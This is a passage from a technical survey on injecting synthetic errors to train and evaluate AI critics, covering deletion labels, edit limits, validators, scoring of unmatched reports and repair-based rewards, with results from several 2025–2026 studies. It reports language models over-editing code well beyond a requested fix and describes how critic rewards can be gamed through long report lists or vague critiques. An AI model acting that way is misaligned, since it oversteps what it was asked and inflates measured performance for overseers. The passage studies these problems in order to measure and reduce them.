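The injector caused the recorded error in `mean_top` by deleting `, reverse=True`, so a critic cannot quote the deleted text from the flawed version. A line diff hides this difficulty because the rest of the line is still there to quote. Zubeldia and colleagues' agent likewise removed the term "−8.7" from a formula. In both cases, the developer can use the smallest complete unit around the gap as the location, such as the call to `sorted` or the whole formula.

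If the injector removes an entire sentence or function, there may be no such unit. Suppose a paper originally stated that two people had rated every interview independently, and the injector deleted that sentence. A good critic would report that the paper gives no evidence that the ratings are reliable. It could reasonably quote the paragraph where the sentence used to be, the table of ratings or the conclusion. If the label listed only one of these locations, a correct report that quoted another would be marked wrong, but if it listed all of them, almost any complaint about the ratings would get credit.

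Some injectors rely on deletions. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) instructs an agent to create bugs by removing pieces of code or the contents of whole files, and then to weaken the tests that would reveal them. It saves the changes to the code and to the tests as two separate diffs. These work well for training a repair agent, because the tests can be run on the repaired code without any record of where the missing lines were. If the code diff were used as a label for a critic, it would consist largely of lines the critic never saw. It may also contain what the prompt calls "compatibility fixes", which keep the remaining code working after the deletion but could contain mistakes of their own.

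For a deletion, the label must describe what is missing and why it matters, and the matching rule must compare the meaning of the critic's report with that description. The diff is still useful because it shows whoever writes the description the exact words the injector removed.

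## Limiting how much the corruption may change

A diff shows an unintended change only after the injector has made it, but developers can prevent some of these changes by limiting what the injector may alter. The limits range from a sentence in the prompt to a program that rejects any edit that fails a set of checks. They remove different causes of collateral errors.

### Asking the model to preserve the rest

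The weakest way to limit the change is to instruct the model to keep it small. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, a study of how a false statement spreads when several language models pass messages to one another. They prompt the injecting model to make "a minimal fluent edit", preserve unrelated content, and return the edit with a description.

The model can change more than instructed, and its description may then omit the extra changes. This matters less in Yu and colleagues' experiment than it would in a test of critics, because another model compares the altered text with the original and scores how much they differ on four kinds of error. An accidental false date would therefore add to the score.

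The best evidence of how well such an instruction works comes from repair, the opposite task. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) asked language models to fix small bugs and measured how much else the models changed.

They took 400 Python problems from an existing benchmark and had a program put one or two small errors into each correct solution, keeping only the results that failed the original tests. The solutions average about ten lines. In half of them, changing one token undoes the damage, and none needs changes to more than two lines. Since Zhu and colleagues know the smallest repair for every program, they can measure what a model changed beyond it:

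excess = *d*(model's repair, faulty program) − *d*(smallest repair, faulty program)

Here *d* is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. The excess is averaged over repairs that pass all the tests.

One of the bugs needs a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and type conversions that no test requires. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models whose repairs always passed, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

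Adding a clause to the prompt that asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The excess fell in every combination, including from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort. The share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The clause takes almost no effort to add and seems worth including, but two-thirds of the average excess remained. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the excess.

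Zhu and colleagues had a model classify 530 of the largest successful repairs from five leading models to see what else they changed. A repair could belong to several categories. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again in a different way. The most worrying 35% changed the function's outputs, its side effects or whether it modifies its inputs. Such a change can break other code that relies on the old behaviour, even though the function still passes its own tests.

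Training reduced the excess further. Zhu and colleagues used four methods to train a four-billion-parameter model on 4,141 corrupted programs, then tested it on kinds of bug that were not in the training data. Before training, the model scored 32.6% on a separate test of general coding ability.

| Training method | Successful repairs | Excess | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the smallest repair | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
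| Imitate the shortest of its own successful repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer its shortest successful repair to its longest | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The first method had the lowest excess, but the model had overfitted to its training bugs and could repair fewer than half of the new ones. Reinforcement learning gave the best balance. Its reward was −0.2 for a failed repair and 0.1 minus the excess for a successful one, so a successful repair with an excess above 0.3 earned less than a failure. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the excess was 0.189. The trained model also made smaller changes when repairing real Java bugs, and its success rate stayed almost the same, at only about 7%.

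These results come from repair, so they apply to injection only by analogy. Zhu and colleagues think that models over-edit because they act as if someone had asked for robust code, and a model told to break a program should be less likely to add input checks. An injector can also change too little, as when Szalontai and colleagues' models returned the original program. Every repair in the average passed its tests, so the excess can't be read as a count of errors.

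Still, an injector can also rewrite code it should leave alone. A developer could train one with a similar reward that requires the intended tests to fail and subtracts points for unnecessary changes. Zhu and colleagues did not try this.

### Letting a program copy the unchanged text

A developer can have the model return only a passage and its replacement, as in *FLAWS*, and use a program to make the change. This is better than asking the model to copy the rest of the item correctly because it removes copying errors outside the replaced passage, which matters most for long items.

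The program still has to find the right passage. Xi and colleagues accepted a close match, but Zubeldia and colleagues require the quoted text to occur exactly once in the paper's source. If the model misquotes a subscript, the program will normally find no match and reject the edit. It also rejects the edit if the same words occur in two places, because the quote doesn't identify which one to change.

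The model can still write anything in the replacement. A cap on edit distance limits this. The table illustrates such a cap with `mean_top`, using the same distance *d* as above to compare the original 30-token function body with several corrupted versions. The first version removes `, reverse=True`, and each of the next three makes that change and one more.

| Change to `mean_top` | Tokens changed | Distance | New errors |
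|---|---|---|---|
| Remove `, reverse=True` | 4 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Also return 1 for an empty list | 5 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Also rename `top` everywhere | 7 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Also divide by `k` | 8 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Full version from the worked example | 10 | 0.33 | 2 |

A cap of 0.25 would exclude the wrong divisor but accept the wrong value for an empty list. Excluding both would require a cap of about 0.15, which would also reject the harmless renaming. That matters little because the developer can ask for another corruption, but choosing 0.15 requires knowing that the intended error takes four tokens. If it took eight, the cap would have to be high enough to allow several small accidental changes.

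Proportional caps also become less useful as the item grows. In a paper of 10,000 words, a 1% limit allows 100 changed words, enough for a whole paragraph of mistakes. An absolute limit is better, but although it stops extensive rewriting, it can't exclude a second error as small as `<=` in place of `<`.

### Inserting one error at a time

Zubeldia and colleagues ask for one edit at a time, which makes edits less likely to interfere with one another. They divide errors into 33 narrow types, such as a digit swap in a headline number or a missing term in an equation. For each injection, the agent receives the paper, a description of one error type, the conditions a passage must meet and a fixed output format. It returns a single "atomic" edit.

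They also divide each paper's 12 errors among three copies, so that each copy has only four: one in its citations, one in its numbers, one in its mathematics and one of a general kind. They chose this arrangement to resemble real papers, but it should also make interference between errors less likely than in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, which has a median of 46 edits per paper.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether a severe error draws a reviewer's attention away from other errors in the same copy, and found no measurable effect. They could not test whether the mere presence of other errors matters, because the single-error copies needed for comparison would have cost too much.

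A sentence can contain several connected facts, so restricting the injector to one place may not restrict it to one fact. *CECOR* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by first breaking a claim into reasoning steps. It uses pairs of false and true claims to train a model that corrects factual errors, and makes each false claim from a true one that combines several pieces of evidence.

Suppose the claim is that the architect of the Sydney Opera House and the physicist Niels Bohr were both born in Denmark. A planning model turns this into a short program with up to three kinds of step. A question step finds who designed the opera house. Two verification steps check whether the architect, Jørn Utzon, was born in Denmark and whether Bohr was. A prediction step combines the results.

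The injector then corrupts one step and leaves the others unchanged. If it changes Bohr's birthplace to Sweden, the new claim is that the architect was born in Denmark and Bohr in Sweden, which contains exactly one error. *CECOR* never corrupts two steps together, because the errors could interact and make the new claim incoherent. If the original claim were instead that the two men were born in the same country, changing both birthplaces to Sweden would leave it true.

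Corrupting one step can still affect several facts. To corrupt a prediction step, the method replaces something that the combined facts share. Here it could replace Denmark with Sweden, which would give both men the wrong birthplace. Under the repair test, this counts as one error if the repair corrects both birthplaces, but a label that mentions only Utzon would be incomplete.

*CECOR* can also introduce extra errors after the injection. It rewrites the whole claim when it turns the altered program back into a fluent sentence, so a fact from an untouched step can change. It then applies five filters, which require the new claim to have a suitable length, differ from the original, still need at least two reasoning steps, read fluently and contradict the evidence. The last filter removes claims where the corruption failed, but it does not remove claims with a second, unintended false fact,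 because they also contradict the evidence.

Accidental errors hardly matter for *CECOR*, because its model learns to turn the false claim back into the complete original, which corrects them along with the intended error. A critic that learns from a description of the corrupted step would not have this protection. Developers who have the original could train a critic to produce a corrected version as well as a list of errors, but the critic would then also learn to undo harmless rewording.

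Some tests need several errors in one item. In *Positional task conditioning for scalable defect detection across product families*, Satyadharma, Roccabruna and Khan (2026) built such a test for Amazon's product catalogue, where a family is a group of listings that differ in attributes such as size or colour. They inserted four kinds of error, including duplicate values, such as "XL" beside "Extra Large", and mixed systems of measurement, such as "Medium" beside "30 inches".

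The order of these insertions can matter. For example, one function might add "Extra Large" as a duplicate of "XL", and another might then replace "Extra Large" with a measurement in inches. The label would still record a duplicate, but the list might no longer contain an obvious one. To prevent such conflicts, Satyadharma and colleagues specify the conditions each injection function requires and the effects it will have. A planner uses these specifications to find an order that respects the dependencies between the errors.

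The synthetic test set has 4,562 defective lists of values and 6,536 recorded defects, so hundreds of the lists must contain more than one kind. The planner makes such combinations safer, but it can only account for effects that the developers wrote down. Some injection functions are fixed programs with predictable effects. Others prompt a language model, for instance to invent a duplicate, and if the model also misspells another value, the developers won't have recorded that effect.

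### Replacing the model with a fixed rule

Zhu, Lim and Kan used fixed rules to create their bugs because they wanted to control each bug's location and type. Their program edits the code's syntax tree. It can shift the end of a slice, flip a comparison, invert a condition or reverse a sort order, and it leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

Inserting flaws by rule prevents copying errors, misquotations and unrequested rewriting, and it gives a reliable label. A rule may still have no effect, which running the tests can reveal, or two rules may interact. Zhu, Lim and Kan applied two rules to 168 of their 400 programs, but they recorded both, so an interaction would not leave an error unlabeled.

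Rules work less well on prose, because a program can't easily tell where one fact ends and another begins. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that keep written records of earlier conversations, and corrupts those records to see how errors spread from memory to answers. A language model normally rewrites the records. If it is told to omit a fact and two attempts fail the checks, a simple rule deletes every sentence that contains the fact.

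The rule always removes the fact, but it also removes everything else in the sentences it deletes. If a record says "Ana adopted a beagle in May, the month she moved to Porto", deleting the sentence to hide the dog's breed would also hide the move. The label would record only the missing breed. The results therefore need checking even when the rule is predictable.

### Checks that an edit must pass

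The strongest systems accept an edit only after testing it. Zubeldia and colleagues use a mechanical validator with four requirements:

- The text to be replaced occurs exactly once, in a file that belongs to the finished paper.
- The replacement differs from it.
- No citation key (the code that links a citation to the reference list) is new, missing or altered.
- The edited paper still compiles.

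The first requirement stops the agent from misquoting the text, misplacing the edit, or editing a leftover file that no reader will see. The second rejects empty edits. The third prevents accidental changes to citations, which are especially likely when the agent rewrites a sentence that cites several papers. The fourth catches broken formatting commands.

All four concern the form of the text, not its meaning, and even some errors of form get through. One of the benchmark's deliberate errors removes a letter from the internal name of a section, so the printed paper refers to "section ?". The paper still compiles and the validator accepted it, so the validator would also accept the same mistake if the agent made it by accident. It also accepted the invented 40% in the core-Sérsic paper, because the edit was in the right place and the paper compiled.

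Jiang and colleagues check the meaning instead. Each corruption is meant to make the assistant fail one particular question. Before accepting an edit to a record, they ask a model several questions about the relevant records. The model must be able to answer the target question correctly from the original records but not from the edited ones. If the edit substitutes a false fact, the model must give that false answer when it reads the edited records. It must still be able to answer other questions about the same part of the conversation.

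That last condition tests directly for collateral errors. In the Ana example, the edited record would no longer show when she moved, so the check would reject it if one of the questions asked about the move. The check can't detect errors in facts that no question covers.

The same idea would work for programs. Developers usually check that a corrupted program fails a test, but they can also choose tests that it should still pass. If the intended error in `mean_top` is the sort order, the function should still return 7 for the list [4, 10] and *k* = 3. A version with only the wrong sort passes this test, while the version that also divides by *k* fails it. Someone must work out in advance which behaviour the intended error should leave intact, and few injectors seem to include that step.

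Jiang and colleagues also use control edits, which reorder the sentences of a record without changing any fact, because any change to an assistant's memory, even a harmless one, can change its answers. The assistant answered 45% of the target questions wrongly after an edit that introduced a false fact, compared with 2% after the control edit. For omissions, the figures were 28% and 3%. A developer could likewise give a critic items with only harmless changes, to learn how much of its behaviour is a reaction to the rewriting.

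They then ran something very close to the repair test, restoring only the corrupted fact for each of 267 wrong answers and asking again. The answer became correct in 209 cases. Another 55 wrong answers were due to chance or also occurred with the control. The answer stayed wrong in the remaining 3 cases, which may be collateral damage, although a later update to the memory could also explain them.

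Three in 267 is about 1%, but the rate among edited records could be nearly 3%. Going by the percentages that Jiang and colleagues report, only about 110 of the wrong answers followed a change to a record's text. The rest came from tests that changed which records the assistant retrieved. The rate also covers only damage that affected the target question, after strict filtering, with the same language model as editor, assistant and judge, so it isn't a general rate of collateral errors. The study does show that a developer can run the repair test automatically on many items.

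### Whether a small edit is a clean one

These limits all push the injector towards smaller changes, and for `mean_top` the smallest change works perfectly. Deleting `, reverse=True` and nothing else gives:

```python
def mean_top(xs, k):
    if not xs:
        return 0
    top = sorted(xs)[:k]
    return sum(top) / len(top)
```

The function now has one new error. The divisor is still correct, the variable names match, and a diff shows a single deletion. Undoing that deletion restores the original, so no inserted error can remain after the repair.

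The same argument applies to any corruption that makes one indivisible change, provided the label describes it correctly. Repairing the recorded error restores the original, which contains no errors that the corruption introduced. Collateral errors can occur only if someone could undo one part of the change and leave another.

An atomic edit, as Zubeldia and colleagues define it, can still introduce more than one error, because the definition limits the number of places changed and not the amount of text. The sentence about the stacked likelihood is one atomic edit, but it adds 36 words and makes three claims. Another atomic edit added both the invented 40% and the invented 75%. A developer who wants to guarantee a single error should check whether any part of the edit could be an error by itself, and count an edit with two such parts as two errors.

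Even a change that can't be split into smaller ones can make several statements wrong. In a paper about black holes in turbulent gas, Zubeldia and colleagues' agent changed a constant from 360 to 370 in one section, but an earlier equation and the conclusion still give 360. In another paper, it changed a running time from 4 minutes to 6. The same sentence gives the running time before the speedup, 13 hours, and a speedup of about 200 times. At 6 minutes, the speedup would be 130 times, so a critic could also object to the abstract, which repeats the claim of 200.

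These conflicts are consequences of the inserted flaw, not collateral errors, but a critic that reports one can still lose marks if only reports of the changed passage count as matches. A small edit makes the label correct, but the label may still not cover everything the critic might reasonably say.

Because the replaced text must occur only once, the agent can't change a constant consistently throughout a paper. If the number appears elsewhere, the edit creates a contradiction. Programs, by contrast, usually define a constant once and use it in many places, so changing a tax rate from 0.20 to 0.02 makes every invoice and refund that depends on it wrong. In both cases, the label should list the affected places as well as the changed one, as Xi and colleagues' labels do.

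### What small edits cost in realism

Real errors are often larger and more complex than a single small change. *CECOR*'s main criticism of earlier methods is that they replace only a name or short phrase, while real false claims can involve several related changes. A writer may rephrase a sentence so that events happen in the wrong order, or replace two related people with two others. A critic trained only on single-word changes may not learn to detect these errors.

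*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared small artificial errors with real ones on the same designs. Its modules are written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Twelve language models received a specification and one module at a time, and had to say whether the module was correct or buggy without running it.

Mahmud had two buggy versions of each of 42 designs. A language model wrote one while trying to produce a correct module, and the other was a synthetic mutant, a correct module with a single operator changed. The 12 models that reviewed them missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). Ten of the 12 missed real bugs more often than mutants. The models wrongly rejected correct modules about equally often in both comparisons (22% and 21%), which makes it less likely that they were simply more suspicious in one of them.

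Mahmud suggests that a mutant has one visibly odd token, while a model's own bug is part of code that the model wrote to look right. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the size of the change, and the real bugs may also involve harder mistakes about timing or logic. The 504 judgements in each group cover only 42 bugs, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the gap. The reviewers also caught more than 94% of the real bugs, so for these models and short modules, testing with mutants instead of real bugs hides only a small number of misses.

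The product catalogue gives a rougher comparison. Satyadharma and colleagues' smallest trained model had an F1 of 96.6% on the synthetic families and 84.2% on real, human-labelled ones. The two sets have a different mix of error types, so realism is only one possible reason for the difference.

A small edit can still be hard to find. The subtle bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT were harder for people to spot than natural ones. A developer can also make many small corruptions and keep the ones that are hard to find. This raises the difficulty without adding unlabelled changes, but it doesn't produce errors that need several coordinated changes.

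For those, the developer can keep longer, natural corruptions and check them afterwards. Mahmud simulated every pair of modules and kept a pair only if the correct version passed its tests and the buggy one failed. But closer inspection showed that six of the 120 "buggy" modules behaved just like the correct ones and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had seemed to miss, so Mahmud removed them from the main results.

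These checks show that a module is buggy, but not how many bugs it has. That is enough when a reviewer only has to answer "correct" or "buggy", because a second bug doesn't change the right answer. To see whether the reviewers had found the actual defect, Mahmud had two language models judge the explanations for 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts. The judges could see both versions of the module and the failed simulation. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models classed as false. About 94% of the explanations named the real defect.

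This procedure needs no label from an injector, so it suits natural errors, but it assumes that there is one real defect to name. To train a critic that should report every error, the developer would also have to separate the changes in each pair's diff and apply the repair test to them. This is practical for a short module with a simulator, but for a research paper it would take an expert many hours. A sensible compromise is to use small edits for most of the training data and keep a smaller set of natural, fully checked errors for testing.

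## Judging reports that match no recorded error

Even a small, well-checked edit can introduce a collateral error. The developer can look for such errors in the finished item before anyone uses it, or change how the scorer treats a critic's reports that match no recorded error.

### Checking the finished item

Wang and colleagues keep a faulty Lean translation only if it compiles and another instance of the model that inserted the error confirms its label. Of 70,832 translations, 52,521 passed both checks. The compiler does little to catch unintended extra errors, since Wang and colleagues attribute most of its rejections to outdated Lean syntax.

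The label check could do much more to find unintended errors, because the checking model sees both the original and the altered version. But if there are several changes, it is instructed to report only the one with the greatest mathematical impact.

One of the theorems, for example, gives the smallest *n* for which any *n* of the whole numbers from 1 to 50 must include the three sides of a right triangle. The injecting model changed one symbol so that the set ends at 49.

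Suppose it had also written *a*² + *b*² = *c* instead of *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The statement would still compile, and the checking model would return only one category and location even if it detected both changes. It might rank the equation error as more important and rewrite the label to match. The shortened set, which the first label recorded, would then become the collateral error.

Lean experts accepted the checking model's output in 207 of 240 cases (86%), and a separate inspection found the right category on 196 of 200 items. Both figures measure whether the label is accurate, not whether it covers every change in meaning. The remedy looks easy to implement, since the prompt could ask for every such change and the developer could discard any item with more than one.

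*SPC* uses results instead of labels, requiring a solver model to succeed at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This is good evidence that the alteration did some damage, because if the solver could still succeed 75% of the time from the altered step, the chance of even four continuations all failing would be only 0.4%.

When an original step and its altered version pass a check that the altered one leads to a wrong final answer, this is no evidence that the alteration made only one error. Suppose the original step calculates the area of a triangle with base 6 and height 4 as half of 6 × 4, which is 12. The altered step reads "6 + 4 = 10, and half of 10 is 6". It adds instead of multiplying, then halves incorrectly. A continuation that relies on this step won't reach the right answer, so the pair passes. The second error makes passing more likely,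 because the solver must correct two mistakes to recover.

This does little harm in *SPC* itself. The critic receives +1 or −1 depending only on whether it correctly judges the step right or wrong, so either error justifies the verdict and mentioning both doesn't lower the reward. But a critic also receives +1 for rejecting a flawed step because of a mistake that isn't there. Because of the 75% threshold, a critic can receive −1 for catching a slip in an original step, if the solver usually corrects that slip later.

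### Ignoring unmatched reports or judging them

A scorer can ignore unmatched reports, as when computing recall, or judge whether each one is true. Zubeldia and colleagues do both in different parts of their benchmark.

Each AI reviewer reads three corrupted copies of every paper and one copy with no inserted errors. For the corrupted copies, three language models from different companies receive the review and the list of inserted errors. They vote on which of those errors the review found, and nobody judges the rest of the review. If the three models are split or unsure, a single model, given the whole paper, decides.

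The clean copies have no list, so the pipeline has to judge the reports themselves. GPT-4.1 first picks out the definite complaints and sorts them into four kinds, each with its own check:

- **Citations:** Two models read the cited papers, and a third breaks any tie.
- **Numbers:** GPT-4.1 turns the complaint into a calculation, a second call confirms that the numbers appear in the paper, and Python runs it.
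- **Mathematics:** One program checks the algebra and another checks the units.
- **General issues:** Three models read the paper and vote.

Every complaint ends up as confirmed, false or ambiguous.

Every report on a clean copy is unmatched, so a scorer that treated unmatched reports as false would mark them all wrong. The pipeline judged few of them clearly false. Excluding two small open models that did badly throughout, the share judged false was below 9% for every reviewer in astrophysics and below 10% for six of nine in machine learning. Some of the remaining reports were ambiguous rather than confirmed, and GPT-4.1 had already removed the tentative ones.

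The share of complaints judged false varied widely by type. Among the stronger systems, the pipeline rejected 30% of the mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, but only 3% of the general ones. Critics may be worse at mathematics, but the checks also differ, and a panel of models may accept false complaints more readily than an algebra program does. The mathematics check comes from Skepthical, the team's own reviewer and one of the systems tested. A person compared the judges' decisions with the reviews for only one paper, and only for the inserted errors, so no person checked these verdicts.

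None of this covers the collateral errors, which exist only in the corrupted copies. A reviewer that objected to the invented 40% in the core-Sérsic paper would get neither credit nor blame for it. The same pipeline could judge the unmatched reports on corrupted copies, but each field has 45 corrupted copies and only 15 clean ones, so it would have about three times as many reviews to process.

### Real bugs missing from the list

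The largest study of unmatched reports uses natural bugs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 open-source software projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that were already in the code and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The team then had coding agents, running ten different models, search the old code for bugs. Agents that audited a whole project at once found under 1% of the collected bugs, so the team split the projects into small groups of files and ran a separate session on each, 740 in all.

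There was no injector, so none of the unmatched reports can describe a collateral error. But the scorer has the same difficulty as in a test with planted errors, because the list of known errors is incomplete.

To match reports to the list, a program first discards pairs that share too little code or wording. A language model then decides whether fixing the root cause of one bug would also fix the other. This is essentially the repair test, except that no repair is made. Paina and colleagues tested this method on 67 matches confirmed by experts. Over five runs, it found 97.6% of them on average, and 98.8% of the matches it made were right. It costs about $5 to $8 per thousand reports.

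The agents look poor when measured against the list of recorded bugs. The best run found 20.8% of them, and at most 8.1% of the reports in any run matched one. Paina and colleagues then had a panel of models examine 100 reports from each of nine models. Two judges tried to demonstrate each reported bug on an input that a real user might supply. If they disagreed, two other judges examined it, and if those also disagreed, the result was inconclusive.

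The panel confirmed 96% of the matched reports and 84% of the unmatched ones. A typical agent's precision was therefore about 7% when measured against the list of recorded errors and about 85% when measured against the panel's judgments.

A human grader judged 180 of the same reports without seeing the panel's verdicts. On the 131 reports that neither side found inconclusive, the grader agreed with the panel 93% of the time. The other 49 were presumably the hardest, and the panel's own percentages also leave out inconclusive results. The true share of real bugs may therefore be somewhat below 85%, but it is very unlikely to be close to 7%.

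The agents and the maintainers also tended to find different kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic, wrong comparisons and similar local mistakes made up 19% of the agents' reports but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a supported format, made up 8% of the agents' reports and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. Paina and colleagues suggest that maintainers mostly fix failures that people notice when they run the code, while agents notice logic that is subtly wrong.

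Waiting longer would only partly complete the list. Based on how quickly maintainers fix old bugs, Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the agents found will remain unfixed for at least a decade.

The 84% shouldn't be applied to critics that review planted errors. These projects average 57,000 lines of code and contain thousands of bugs, so an agent has plenty of real ones to report, while a ten-line function with one planted error has far fewer. But with planted errors too, a low match rate alone is almost no help in estimating how many of a critic's reports are false.

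### Long lists and mistaken judges

Ignoring unmatched reports avoids penalizing critics for the many that are true, but it leaves recall as the score, and recall rewards long lists. In Paina and colleagues' experiment, recall was strongly correlated with the number of reports (0.94). GPT-5.6 Luna made 2,027 reports at its lowest effort setting and found 5.3% of the listed bugs. At its highest setting, it made 6,636 and found 17.3%.

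Those extra reports matched the list about as often as the earlier ones, so Luna seems to have searched harder instead of guessing. Muse Spark 1.3 is more worrying. It found slightly more of the listed bugs than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (15.9% against 15.2%), but it made 8,372 reports, compared with DeepSeek's 5,019. The panel confirmed only 64% to 73% of the reports from Muse Spark and two other models, compared with 89% to 95% for most others. Ranking by recall alone would put Muse Spark above DeepSeek and ignore the work of reading 3,353 more reports.

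Judging each unmatched report takes away the reward for guessing, but judges make mistakes, and these matter most when true reports are rare. Suppose a judge is right about 93% of reports, whether they are true or false, and a critic makes 1,000 unmatched reports:

| True reports | True ones confirmed | False ones confirmed | Share of confirmed reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | 781 | 11 | 99% |
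| 50 | 47 | 67 | 41% |

The first row resembles the software projects. The second is probably closer to a set of short, carefully edited items, where few unmatched reports describe a real error. The same judge would be wrong about most of the errors it confirmed in that set.

The problem remains when people do the judging. Paina and colleagues had an agent with access to each project's history check their list of maintainers' bugs, and it rejected 8.5% of them as mistaken. A person also checked a sample of 100 by hand and rejected 12. The agent rejected 17 of the same sample, including only 6 of the person's 12. The two agreed little more than chance would predict, even though someone had apparently found and fixed these bugs. Paina and colleagues kept the whole list.

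A developer can give a judge of collateral errors the original and the diff, which these judges lacked. The judge can then require that a report point to something the injector changed, or to something that conflicts with that change. For a program, the judge can also require an input on which the corrupted version fails and the original doesn't. Such evidence is harder to fake than a persuasive explanation, which matters in training because a critic can learn what kind of false claim a judge tends to accept.

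A cautious scoring rule would give credit only for recorded errors, deduct marks only for reports that the judge confidently rejects, and ignore all other reports. A critique of the corrupted `mean_top` that reports both the sort and the division would then score the same as one that reports only the sort. If the developer wants critics to look for unrecorded errors, it is better to add each confirmed one to the label.

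### Comparing reports on the two versions

A developer who has the original can also run the critic on it in a separate session and compare the two sets of reports. In `mean_top`, the crash at *k* = 0 is in both versions, so a critic may report it both times. A report about the division can be correct only for the corrupted version.

An unmatched report that appears on both the original and corrupted versions probably describes a pre-existing error or is a false alarm that the critic raises either way. If it appears only on the corrupted version, it may be a false alarm, or it may describe a collateral error or a consequence of the recorded error that the matching rule didn't recognise. A judge is therefore still needed, but comparing the versions leaves fewer reports to examine.

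Critics don't report the same things every time, which complicates this. Suppose a critic notices the crash at *k* = 0 in half of its runs. With one run on each version, there is a 25% chance that it reports the crash only on the corrupted one, which makes an old error look new. Five runs on the original would help, since the chance that all five miss the crash is about 3%. But asking a judge whether each new report also holds for the original takes less compute, and it doesn't require the critic to find the same error twice.

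The developer can also compare averages over many items. If a critic makes an average of 8 unmatched reports per original and 8.5 per corrupted version, the corruption has added about one report for every two items. Some of these will describe consequences of the inserted error, and some may be false alarms caused by odd wording. Control copies with only harmless changes would help measure those false alarms.

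Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark already allows such a comparison, although they use the clean copies only to measure false alarms. The same reviewers read all four copies of each paper, and each corrupted copy contains different inserted errors. If several reviewers make the same unmatched complaint about one corrupted copy and none make it about the other three copies, the complaint is a strong candidate for a collateral error. The 12 reviewers in astrophysics and 11 in machine learning produced about a thousand reviews of corrupted papers that could be searched for such complaints.

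This method only sorts critics' reports, so it misses any error that no critic reports and can't show that an item is free of collateral errors.

### Rewarding a successful repair

A critic can also learn without any record of the errors. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the critic reads a program and writes a critique, and a second model uses the critique to revise the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The programs were a model's attempts at programming problems, with no planted errors, but the same reward would work on corrupted programs.

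Take three critiques of the corrupted `mean_top`, and suppose that the second model fixes exactly what each one reports. If the tests include a list with fewer than *k* values, the rewards and the resulting GRPO advantages are:

| Critique | Fault that remains | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sort | Division | 0 | −0.71 |
| B: sort and division | None | 1 | +1.41 |
| C: division | Sort | 0 | −0.71 |

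F1 gives the same advantages when the record contains both errors, but here nobody had to record either one. If the tests use only longer lists, A also earns 1, and mentioning the division neither raises nor lowers the critic's reward.

Xie and colleagues tested their critic on difficult competition problems. The model that wrote the programs solved 7.9% of the problems unaided, 11.8% after one round of criticism and revision, and 15.2% after three rounds. With an untrained critic, it solved only 8.4% after one round.

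Training also made the critic less harmful. In one round, revisions based on the untrained critic's advice turned 2.3% of all programs from wrong to right and 1.8% from right to wrong. With the trained critic, the figures were 4.7% and 0.85%. The reward therefore discourages false alarms, at least those that lead the second model to break working code.

For mathematics, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, combine this idea with a reward for the critic's verdict:

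reward = *V* + λ × *R*

*V* is 1 if the critic correctly judges the solution right or wrong, and 0 otherwise. *R* is the share of revised solutions that reach the right answer, and it counts only if the critic correctly judged the original solution wrong. The weight λ sets how much *R* counts.

They added *R* because critics can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Imitation training raised one critic's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6% on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. But when a model revised solutions using that critic's feedback, only 15.0% of the revised solutions were right, compared with 14.5% before the training. Many of the critiques were shallow, mathematically wrong, or too vague to act on.

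Reinforcement learning with only the verdict reward raised the success rate of the revisions to 18.5%, and further training with *R* raised it to 21.2%. With a stronger model, adding *R* improved results by about one percentage point on the same competition but made them slightly worse on the previous year's. The training with *R* came after the other training, so some of the gain may come from training for longer.

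These rewards can also give a critique too much credit, because the second model may fix errors the critique didn't mention. If critique A mentions only the sort and the second model fixes the wrong divisor on its own, the program passes and A earns full marks. Even "check the last two lines" might be enough for a capable model to fix the program.

A critic can also avoid a penalty for false claims, even though they waste readers' time. Suppose B also claimed that the function crashes on an empty list. The second model might add another check for empty lists, which would be redundant but harmless. The program would still pass, so B would not be penalized.

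A third gap is that Xie and colleagues' reward may give no credit for a nearly complete critique. If a program has five errors and the critic finds four, the revised program probably fails a test, and the reward is 0, the same as for finding none. On items with many planted errors, most critiques would score 0 and the critic would learn little. Rewarding the share of tests passed would reduce this problem, although the tests may cover some errors far better than others.

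In mathematics, checking only the final answer causes a different mistake. Tang, Xiang and colleagues count a solution as right if its answer is right. If an injector accidentally adds a false statement that doesn't affect the answer, a critic that calls the solution wrong because of it still loses the verdict reward, even though no error label is involved.

All of this requires tests or a known answer, and a research paper has neither. A model asked whether the revised paper is correct would face the same difficulty as one asked to judge the critic's reports.

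### Estimating the errors that nobody found

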